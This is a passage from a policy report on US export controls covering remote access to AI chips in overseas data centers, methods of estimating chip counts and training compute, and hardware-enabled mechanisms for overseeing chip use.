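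The control covers chips under ECCN 3A090, computers that contain them, and related software and technology, so it applies to TPUs and Trainium chips just as it does to Nvidia's GPUs. According to Morrison Foerster, building such a chip into a foreign-made machine does not avoid the control, because the usual exemption for foreign goods with little American content does not apply.

In the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. A supplier that never asks whom a data center will serve is therefore taking a risk. BIS also expects data centers, foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership.

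The control can also apply after a chip is installed. Suppose a cloud company imports GPUs into Ireland for European customers and signs up a large Chinese customer a year later. The GPUs stay where they are, but the change of use counts as a transfer. The owner or operator then needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export.

Data centers that were already serving restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, or until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS can't block chips that have already been delivered, but it can restrict the operator's supply of new ones, which is a serious threat to any cloud company that needs to keep expanding.

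BIS will review applications case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial that a Chinese company faces when it wants chips for its own data center abroad.

The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers or videos to social media users. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could be valuable to ByteDance, since TikTok depends on recommendations. But a chip that ranks videos can train a language model at other times, and some newer recommender systems use designs similar to those of language models. Anyone who relies on the exception will therefore need some evidence of what the chips are doing.

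### The threshold in chips

A volume of computing power is significant if its aggregate TPP, the US performance measure summed over all the chips involved, exceeds 12,000,000. Dividing this threshold by the TPP of one chip gives the equivalent number of chips.

| Chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold | Approximate equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | about 758 | 95 servers of 8 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 20,160 | about 595 | 4 systems of 144 |
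| Google Ironwood | 36,912 | about 325 | 5 racks of 64 |

These are small numbers for a large cloud company. A full Ironwood superpod of 9,216 chips is about 28 times the threshold.

Still, a customer can do a lot of work below the threshold. TPP is a rate, so the threshold limits how much computing power a customer has at one time but not how long they keep it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours. That cluster's total TPP was 2.7 times the threshold. But a customer with 757 H200s, just under the limit, could use the same number of chip-hours in about five months. Read literally, the rule would treat that customer less strictly than one that rented 800 H200s for one afternoon.

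A customer could also split its rentals among operators. If it rented 750 H200s from each of ten unrelated cloud companies, it would have 7,500, but no single operator would see a total above the threshold. The links between the ten sites would probably be too slow to train one large model efficiently, but the customer could use the chips to run finished models or generate training data. Splitting rentals is harder with custom chips. Few companies other than Google rent out TPUs, and only Amazon's cloud offers Trainium on a large scale, so a customer that wants many of either has to get most of them from one operator.

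The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Google's and Amazon's foreign data centers could well fit this description, while a small company with two separate sites might not. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power for restricted customers from the rest. That would simplify the count, but it could also help an operator stay below the threshold.

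### What an operator has to record

To know when a customer crosses the threshold, an operator has to keep a running total:

aggregate TPP = sum of (number of chips × TPP of each chip) for all chips the customer can use at the same time across linked sites

Here is how the total could grow for an invented Chinese group that rents from an operator with two linked data centers, one in Ireland and one in Finland:

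| Day | New rental | Added TPP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The parent company rents 300 H200s in Ireland | 4,749,600 | 4,749,600 |
| 8 | A Dutch subsidiary rents 150 Ironwood chips in Finland | 5,536,800 | 10,286,400 |
| 15 | A reseller gives the subsidiary 50 more Ironwood chips | 1,845,600 | 12,132,000 |

No single rental comes near the threshold. The operator would notice the crossing on day 15 only if it knew that the Dutch company had a Chinese parent, treated the two sites as linked and required the reseller to name its customers. The rule covers indirect access, so the operator has to identify the customers behind the reseller.

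For each rental, a usable log would need to record the model and number of chips, the site, the start and end times, and the legal name and ultimate parent of the company using the chips. If the operator relies on the recommender exception, the log would also have to record what the work was for. The operator would need to recheck ownership from time to time, because a customer becomes restricted if a Chinese company buys it, even if its rental stays the same.

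Operators may also have to decide whether to combine the computing power used by different restricted customers. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". A cautious operator would track both the total for each customer and the combined total. Usage is also hard to attribute when chips answer short requests from thousands of customers, since no chip is assigned to any one of them. The operator could divide the computing power among customers according to their share of the running time, but this would be an estimate.

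Latham & Watkins recommends that cloud companies screen their customers, check internet addresses, manage who can log in and keep audit logs. Internet addresses are weak evidence because the rule depends on where the customer's parent company is, and an engineer at ByteDance's Singapore office has a Singaporean address.

BIS could attach more conditions to a license, perhaps like those in its January 2026 policy on chip exports to China. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, that policy requires an applicant whose chips will go to a cloud company to verify that nobody will transfer model weights trained on those chips to an undisclosed user without BIS's authorization. Weights are the numbers that make up a finished model. A cloud company that rents out whole machines may struggle to enforce this, because it can't easily tell a file of weights from any other large download.

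### Two kinds of operator

A small Finnish cloud company that bought 1,000 H200s, with a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, would pass the threshold if it rented them all to one Chinese developer. Nvidia and the server maker would each have reason to ask about this before the sale, because either could be liable for shipping the chips if it knew of the prohibited use. The company would also have to use Nvidia's monitoring tool once Nvidia's new requirement for foreign neoclouds takes effect. But it may know little about its customers' work, because it often rents out whole servers, and the customers install their own software and encrypt their data.

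Google designs its TPUs, owns them and rents them out. Customers' programs normally pass through software that Google wrote, so Google is well placed to record which chips worked together, for how long and at what load. It may also be able to infer the type of work. For example, TPUs contain units called SparseCores, which speed up the large lookup tables common in recommender systems. If a customer claimed the recommender exception but hardly used those tables, Google would have reason to question the claim. Google could also cut off a customer within minutes, without having to recover any hardware.

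Google is also responsible for more of the chain, because it decides where the chips go, owns the data center and signs the rental contract. If a restricted customer gets too much computing power, Google can't blame a distributor, and BIS knows whose records to demand. The November rule's exclusion for American companies in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries removes only the license requirement based on destination, so Google would still need a license to serve a Chinese customer above the threshold from Singapore.

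The weakness is that no separate supplier checks Google's answers. Broadcom might have a duty to ask questions if it ships TPUs directly to a foreign site, but it is badly placed to examine the cloud accounts of one of its largest customers. Google would have to investigate for itself and turn away revenue based on what it found. An Nvidia customer has to deal with at least one other company that could lose its export privileges if the customer's answers are false.

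A separate supplier is only a modest safeguard because it also earns money from the sale. Nvidia sold large numbers of GPUs to Megaspeed, the Singapore company now under US investigation. Google's detailed records would probably be more useful to BIS than a supplier's questionnaire if BIS or an independent auditor regularly checked them. If nobody outside Google looks at the records, the small cloud company's arrangement has an advantage because its supplier at least asks it questions.

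### Chips on American soil

The November control doesn't cover renting out a chip that stays in the United States. Amazon would not need a license under § 744.24 to rent a Chinese company thousands of Trainium chips at its site in Indiana, but it would need one to rent that company more than about 595 Trainium3 chips in Ireland. Separate rules still restrict American companies from knowingly supporting foreign work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

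This gap matters especially for custom chips because some of the largest groups of them are in American data centers. It could also encourage Chinese customers to move their rentals from Malaysia to the United States. BIS might see some benefit in that, since US authorities can more easily search an American building and question its staff, but the customer would still get the same computing power.

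In January 2024 BIS also proposed customer checks that would apply within the United States. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to collect identifying information about their customers, much as banks do. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the proposal would also have allowed special measures against foreign users who used American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The checks could have shown who was renting TPUs in Iowa, but they would not have limited how much anyone rented.

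The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority to license remote access to chips, including chips in the United States. The House first passed a version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version on January 12, 2026, by 369 to 22. In December 2025, Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill, which went to the Senate Banking Committee.

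McCormick said then that BIS had no authority to require a license when someone uses American chips remotely to train a model. BIS avoided this limit for chips abroad by regulating how the chips are moved and used, but that method doesn't work for a chip that never leaves Indiana.

The bill would restrict customers only after BIS wrote rules on which items, users and purposes need a license. Latham & Watkins notes that the authority is broad enough to cover many items other than AI chips. The bill's definition covers deliberate, reckless and negligent access, but only if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

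The Remote Access Security Act may become law through the annual defense bill. According to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), Senator Jim Banks said in early December that the package contained his own bill and export control legislation from McCormick, Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts. McCormick's measure could be the Remote Access Security Act, but this can't be confirmed until the final text is public.

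A more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer argues that companies need legal clarity before they report their customers. The reports could provide useful leads, but a company that would rather keep a customer could choose not to report it.

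### Objections to the November rule

BIS issued the rule as an "interim final" rule, which took effect before the public could comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department relied on its powers under a 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice. The public can comment until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers to be key issues for the industry.

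The rule's drafting was also unusual. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. This doesn't make the rule wrong, but BIS staff will have to interpret and enforce wording that others wrote.

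The most serious legal dispute concerns data centers that were already serving Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of those deployments "significant but contestable".

BIS presents the new control as a "logical extension" of an older one. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is. BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, that this requirement still applied after its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS reasons that if ByteDance needs a license to own GPUs in Malaysia, it should not be able to get the same computing power by renting them there.

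The disagreement seems to be about what it means for a chip to be "for" a company, the word BIS uses to describe the older requirement. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company bought GPUs in 2024 to fill a contract with ByteDance. BIS could argue that the GPUs were for ByteDance, so the shipment needed a license. The cloud company could reply that ByteDance received a service and never took possession of a chip, and that BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions treated such services as outside the regulations. Wiley Rein supports the cloud company's position, writing that US export controls did not bar data centers from providing such remote access before November 2026.

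The cloud company seems to have the better argument on whether the older requirement covered rentals. If it did, BIS would have had much less need for a new section with its own threshold and a 90-day period for existing services. BIS has a stronger policy argument for covering rentals in the future, because renting gives a developer most of what it would get from owning the chips.

The May guidance did not, "until further notice", require bona fide data center operators to stop using their chips. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads this as covering data centers that may have received chips without a valid license. An operator that relied on the guidance to keep serving a large Chinese customer now has until February 17 to get a license, but to apply, it must tell BIS about a deployment that BIS may consider unlawful from the start.

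## Counting chips and training compute

BIS's November rule makes cloud operators add up the chips that a restricted customer can use at one time. Policymakers and researchers also want two broader counts: how many AI chips exist and who holds them, and a model's training compute, which is the total number of operations used to train it. Neither count can replace the other, because a company can own a million chips and use most of them to serve customers, or own far fewer and put them all into one training run.

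Chip counts and training compute are harder for outsiders to estimate when the chips are custom. Google, for example, doesn't say how many TPUs it has or how heavily it uses them.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

The most detailed public count comes from Epoch AI, which uses a different method for each designer. For Nvidia, it calculates:

number of chips = hardware revenue × share earned from that model ÷ average price

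Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter. Its executives give rough shares for each generation of GPU on earnings calls, and analysts and the press supply the prices. Revenue of $1 billion represents 40,000 H100s at $25,000 each, or about 33,000 at $30,000 each.

Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch AI's model of chip shipments. He said in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. The 3 million counts each Blackwell package as one GPU. Huang's slide showed 6 million because Nvidia had begun to count the two dies in each package separately. A limit on the number of chips therefore has to define what counts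 as one chip.

### Working out TPU numbers from Broadcom's revenue

For TPUs, Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's accounts. In its 2024 financial year, Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors, and its executives said that 65 to 70% of such revenue came from custom accelerators, which implies about $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The main customers were Google and Meta. Meta spent $987 million with Broadcom, which leaves roughly $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google. The Meta figure is public only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board, which obliged Meta to disclose its dealings with his company.

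Google's price per chip is also secret, so Epoch AI estimates what the chip costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

An Ironwood TPU costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make, including the logic dies, memory, packaging and assembly. If the cost is $5,000 and the seller's margin is 60%, Google pays $12,500. Margins of 50% and 65% would give prices of $10,000 and about $14,300. Epoch AI's median estimate of the price is $12,000, but one research firm estimated $8,000. At that price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

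The result also depends on which TPUs Google was buying. With $1 billion, Google could buy about 244,000 of the previous generation, the v6e, or 83,000 Ironwoods. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its model to assume that Google switches generations faster. This raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%.

This method will probably get less reliable as Broadcom gains customers. Anthropic now buys TPU racks from Broadcom directly, and Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's first chip in its fiscal third quarter of 2026, as Millward reports. Analysts will have to divide Broadcom's revenue among several companies that don't publish what they spend. Any TPUs Google orders through MediaTek won't appear in Broadcom's revenue.

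### Amazon's one sentence about Trainium

Amazon's own subsidiary develops Trainium, so Amazon's spending is harder to trace through a supplier's accounts than Google's is through Broadcom's. Epoch AI at first based its estimate on Project Rainier, the group of Amazon data centers that serves Anthropic. It estimated that two sites held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, then scaled that figure up to account for chips elsewhere. Its published total was about 2.5 million.

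On February 5, 2026, Amazon said in its quarterly results that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI adopted that figure in March, replacing an estimate about 1.8 times as high. The correction lowers Trainium2's estimated share of the world's AI compute from 7% or more to less than 5%. Trainium2 and Google's TPUs together make up slightly under a quarter of the total.

Amazon's statement is better evidence than Epoch AI's original inference, but nobody outside the company has checked it. Amazon also didn't say whether "landed" meant delivered or running.

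### Error ranges and missing chips

Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. It has most confidence in its Nvidia figures and least in those for Trainium. Its January 2026 estimates of shipments in the third quarter of 2025 illustrate the difference:

| Chip | Central estimate | 90% interval | Error range |
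|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 541,000 | 461,000 to 638,000 | −15% to +18% |
| Google TPU v6e | 729,000 | 563,000 to 921,000 | −23% to +26% |
| Google Ironwood | 51,000 | 24,000 to 78,000 | −53% to +53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 575,000, since reduced | None | Unknown |

The estimate for Ironwood has a wide range because the chip had just entered production. Broadcom's revenue constrains the estimate of total TPUs but gives little information about how Google divided its orders between an old chip and a new one. This method therefore measures new chips worst, though overseers are likely to be most interested in them.

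Epoch AI's database left out Meta's and Microsoft's chips in February 2026. It also left out Trainium3, because Amazon had given no numbers for it. Epoch AI thinks most of the MTIA chips Meta had deployed by March 2026 were older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. It believes the designers missing from its database together supply less than 10% of the world's AI compute. That seems reasonable for 2025, but OpenAI's chip and Meta's new generations could increase the missing share.

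Researchers can know how many chips exist without knowing who holds them. Epoch AI assigned every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon, which was sensible while neither company sold them. It plans to revisit the method now that Anthropic is buying its own TPUs.

### What an H100-equivalent hides

H100-equivalents are based only on peak 8-bit speed, so an H200 counts as one H100 even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80. Nvidia's H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, although its memory is faster than the H100's.

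When a model is answering questions (inference), the chips have to read its weights from memory to generate each token (a word or part of one), and their arithmetic units can sit idle while they wait. Ironwood has 2.3 times the 8-bit speed of an H200 but only about 1.5 times the memory bandwidth. Its H100-equivalent figure may therefore greatly overstate its value for some inference work. Epoch AI says its conversions are most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

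The links between chips also matter. A superpod of 9,216 Ironwoods has as many H100-equivalents as the same number of Ironwoods scattered over a hundred sites, but only the superpod is well suited to training one very large model.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li used this index and found that capacity for agentic inference, which means running AI agents on long tasks, grew 4.6 times in a year, while total 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times. An overseer who tracked only H100-equivalents would have badly underestimated how fast the world's capacity to run AI agents was growing.

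No single index will suit every purpose. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the balance between arithmetic and memory that agents need varies substantially with the task and the model's architecture. A chatbot and an agent that operates a computer can put quite different demands on the same chip.

A better index also requires more facts about each chip. Epoch AI had to estimate the memory specifications of Trainium chips to calculate the total memory bandwidth shipped. If a custom chip has no data sheet, an analyst may be able to guess its peak speed but know nothing about the links between chips.

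### Counting operations from the hardware

To calculate training compute from the chips, a developer multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of their peak performance that chips achieve on useful work. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data and for each other.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 Ironwood TPUs for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. At Ironwood's 8-bit peak and 35% utilization, the total is:

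10,000 × 4.614 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 operations

If the run used 16-bit numbers, the peak would be half as high and the total about 6 × 10^25. The table shows how long this cluster would take to reach two legal thresholds, 10^25 in the European Union and 10^26 in California.

| Number format | Operations in 90 days | Days to reach 10^25 | Days to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
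| 8-bit | 1.26 × 10^26 | 7 | 72 |
| 16-bit | 6.3 × 10^25 | 14 | 143 |

The choice of format therefore determines whether the 90-day run crosses California's threshold, although the run crosses the EU's either way. The two rows describe different amounts of training, because a given model and dataset need about the same number of operations in either format and chips finish sooner in 8-bit. The developer knows which format it used, but an outsider who knows only the number of chips and the dates has to guess. Many runs also mix formats, so their true totals fall somewhere between the two rows.

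Small uncertainties in each input multiply into a large uncertainty in total training compute. An outsider might estimate that the developer used 8,000 to 12,000 chips for 70 to 110 days at 25 to 45% utilization. If the number format is also unknown, the total could be anywhere from 2.8 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26 operations, a more than eightfold range.

A factor of two matters only briefly for developers at the frontier, because training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, and used about 5 × 10^26 operations. The format matters more for companies further behind, whose largest runs are only now approaching 10^26.

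### Counting operations from the model and its data

A developer can also calculate training compute without knowing anything about the chips. For each token of training data, the model does about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

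Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 42 trillion tokens would take about 1.26 × 10^26 operations, the same as the 8-bit Ironwood run. This total would be the same on GPUs, TPUs or a secret chip.

The two methods can be checked against each other using DeepSeek's V3. Like many models, V3 activates only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count toward training compute. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Its H800s ran for 2.8 million chip-hours. At full 8-bit speed, they could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in that time, so they achieved roughly 16% of their peak. An outsider who assumed 35% would have estimated about twice the actual number of operations.

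A regulator could apply the same test to the Ironwood example. At full 8-bit speed, the cluster could perform 3.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the developer declared a total of 10^25, that would imply utilization under 3%, and the regulator should ask what else the chips were doing. A declared total of 6 × 10^25 would imply 17%, about the same as DeepSeek's. A regulator could therefore use the test to detect a large understatement, but not to settle a dispute over a factor of two.

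Later stages of training complicate the formula. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task and learns from those that succeed. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six more. A developer has to count the operations from every stage, including those spent on discarded attempts if the law covers them. Very long documents also add operations that the formula leaves out.

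The main problem for outsiders is that most leading developers keep the size of their models and datasets secret. Anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters, but the hardware used to train it is often unknown. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's model-sharing site in May 2026. It searched their documentation, code pages and papers for signs of which chips were used in training, and found that the choice of hardware varies widely and developers disclose little about it.

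### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. Unless that argument succeeds, it has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

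The cumulative total includes computing that makes the model more capable before release, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The provider has to record the compute, training time and energy use in its technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request. The Act does not require the provider to publish the compute figure.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let providers estimate training compute from the hardware or from the model's architecture, with formulas like the two above. Providers should make an estimate before a large training run starts, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. An estimate based on the wrong number format would be half or double the true figure, far outside that margin. A developer with a custom chip can comply without giving anyone the chip's specification, because the architecture method doesn't use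 it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers don't have to publish how much compute they used, and the law prescribes no method for calculating it.

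The EU's AI Act counts only floating-point operations, while California's law also counts integer ones, a difference that could matter for custom chips. Google has published software for training models on TPUs with 8-bit integers, so a developer could try to argue that part of such a run doesn't count in Europe, though that argument would fit the Act's wording better than its purpose.

Neither law adjusts for bit length, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. This keeps the laws simple. But TPP, the US measure of a chip's performance, does adjust for bit length, so a regulator can't calculate training compute from a chip's TPP without finding out which number format the developer used.

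Neither law requires developers to publish the number, so a researcher can usually tell only whether a company treats its model as covered. The Commission, however, can ask for the documentation and fine a provider that withholds it.

### Checking the numbers against electricity use

Electricity limits how many chips can run at a site, whoever designed them. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate the power, compute and construction schedules of large data centers, according to its *Epoch Impact Report 2025*. To estimate the number of chips at a site, an analyst first subtracts the power for cooling and other building systems, which can bring the site's total to between 1.1 and 1.7 times what the computing equipment uses. The analyst then divides the remaining power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.

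The table applies this to 100 megawatts of computing equipment, mostly using figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The Ironwood row is a rougher calculation that combines the chip's rated power of 960 watts with the overhead of an Nvidia GB200 server.

| Chip | Watts per chip, with overhead | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,453 | 68,800 | 68,800 |
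| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 | 114,800 | 75,400 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 | 47,800 | 121,000 |
| Google Ironwood | about 1,670 | 59,800 | 139,000 |

An analyst who knew the site's power but not which chip it used could estimate its compute to within about a factor of two, which is useful when a chip has no public specification. The upper figure isn't a firm limit, because a new chip could be more efficient than any of these.

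Estimating computing capacity from power use has worked well for OpenAI. The company disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing came to 1.64 million. But the power estimate assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips matches the mix Nvidia sells overall, and this will become less true as OpenAI adds its own chips and TPUs.

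The evidence for Anthropic, which uses Trainium, TPUs and GPUs, is less consistent. In a memo to its investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including the lower cost of custom chips and a late surge in Anthropic's capacity. OpenAI's estimate also deserves some suspicion because the two companies are rivals. Rental spending is a poor guide to computing power when outsiders don't know what a customer pays for each kind of chip.

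Satellite images show large new sites much better than chips spread among older buildings. Epoch AI's early Trainium2 estimate was too high mostly because of what Epoch AI assumed about places it couldn't observe. If the two Rainier sites held about 1 million chips, they had around 70% of Amazon's total, a much larger share than Epoch AI had assumed.

Satellite images also cannot reveal a particular training run. The 10,000 Ironwoods in the earlier example would draw about 17 megawatts. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Amazon's Indiana site at about 1.1 gigawatts, so a run that crossed California's threshold could use only 1.5% of a similar site's power capacity for three months.

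### Foundry records and chips without data sheets

Analysts can also count chips at the manufacturing stage. Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's advanced logic production, high-bandwidth memory and packaging goes to each of four chip designers, including Google and Amazon.

This kind of evidence gave an accurate estimate for Trainium2. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast production of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that 2025 production was about four times that of 2024. Together, these estimates give a two-year total of about 1.4 million, the figure Amazon later announced. One accurate estimate could be luck, especially when it relies on a forecast, but this one was much closer than the estimate based on the buildings.

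Customs records can also help, because chips that are never sold still cross borders. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a database that combines customs and production data to estimate where AI chips end up. In its estimates, 72% of the compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Customs categories are broad, so these records are better for estimating national totals than for counting one company's TPUs.

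If a developer published nothing about its chip, an analyst could roughly estimate the chip's speed from the die area in TSMC's records. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second with a die of 814 square millimeters, so a chip with two such dies might reach about 4,000 trillion. A GB200's GPU, which has two dies of about that size, reaches about 5,000 trillion, so the estimate would have been about 20% too low. That is accurate enough for a chip count. The method would be less reliable for an unusual design that devotes much of its die area to memory.

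The foundry's records can't show utilization or number format, because those depend on what the developer does after delivery. A meter on the chip could record both, but today a regulator would have to rely on the developer's logs. The regulator would therefore do better to ask first for the model's size and the amount of training data, which it can use without understanding the chip. An inspector could check the size against the finished model. The amount of data is harder to confirm, because a developer could leave some training stages out of its records.

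## Building oversight functions into custom chips

A regulator who wants to know how many operations a training run used has to rely on the developer's logs. Several researchers have designed chips that would record this themselves, and some of these chips would also stop working if their owner broke a rule. Such functions are called hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs). Location verification is the simplest of them and the closest to wide use. The others measure or limit the work a chip does.

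*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the main designs and how an owner might defeat them. It grew out of a 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for readiness, from those a government could deploy now to those that are only concepts.

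### Meters that sign their readings

O'Gara and colleagues describe a meter that would work in four steps:

1. The chip generates a secret key and a matching public key, and the overseer records the public key before metering starts.
2. A protected part of the chip counts something that rises with use, such as clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace the chip's work.
3. The chip signs the count with its secret key and sends it to the overseer.
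4. The overseer checks the signature, which shows that the reading came from that chip and that nobody has altered it since.

Clock cycles are fairly easy to count securely, but the count gives only an upper limit on the work done. An H100 can perform about 1.1 million 8-bit operations per cycle. Suppose 10,000 H100s each run for 10^16 cycles, or about two months. Together they could perform at most 1.1 × 10^26 operations, slightly above California's threshold. At 35% utilization, the total would be under 4 × 10^25.

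To do the same calculation for a custom chip, the overseer needs to know how many operations the chip can perform per cycle. If the developer has never published a specification, the overseer could receive a genuine, signed figure and have no way to convert it into operations.

Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. Ansari considers reusing these counters the cheapest way to build a meter, but also the weakest, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. The counters might be good enough for a cooperative company under domestic regulation.

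A signed reading doesn't show which model the chip was working on, and a developer could report only some of its chips. Software can help by recognizing training from its pattern of power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against a developer trying to disguise its work.

### Licenses that run out

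An offline license, a digital file unrelated to export licenses, would let a chip do a fixed amount of work before it needed a new license. The regulator writes and signs a message containing the chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance, such as a number of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature using a public key stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. It then loads the allowance and counts down as it works. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down, in one version to 1% of its normal performance.

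The message's signature prevents the owner from forging a license, its identity number prevents one license from being used on multiple chips, and its serial number prevents the owner from reusing an old license. Intel has sold processors with a similar system, Intel On Demand, in which customers pay for licenses that unlock extra functions.

An owner could still attack the meter or the circuit that slows the chip. One defense is to spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie with fewer than 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks the estimate looks low, because each block would also need protection against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage.

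Licensing gives whoever holds the signing key the power to shut down the chips. If Google held the key for its own TPUs, the license would restrict nothing. If a government held it, Google and every customer who rented a TPU would depend on that government to keep their services running.

### Limits on how many chips can work together

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips with fast links between them, so limiting these links could restrict large training runs without affecting smaller uses. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer assembles a group of chips that can communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. With an adjustable cap, chips check each other's identities before exchanging data, and a regulator can raise or lower the number that may connect. Encrypting the links would help enforce either limit,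 because a chip without the right key could not read the others' data.

A fixed set is awkward to maintain because chips in large clusters fail regularly, and replacements have to be able to join the set without making it possible to add extra chips. The size of the set is also hard to choose. At 35% utilization, a single Ironwood superpod of 9,216 chips could perform 10^26 8-bit operations in about 78 days, so a useful limit would have to be well below the size of a system that Google already runs.

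Slow links may not be enough to separate the groups of chips either. One proposal would limit each group's outside traffic to less than 1 gigabyte per second. Updating a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, means sending 1,000 gigabytes. If a whole group shared one connection at that speed, each update would take about 17 minutes. That is far too slow for ordinary training, in which chips exchange updates every few seconds. But the sites that trained INTELLECT-1, which were on different continents, synchronized only once every 38 minutes. INTELLECT-1 was far smaller than a leading model, and it is unclear whether such methods can produce models that compete with the leading ones. If they can, limiting link speeds will be much less useful.

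### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

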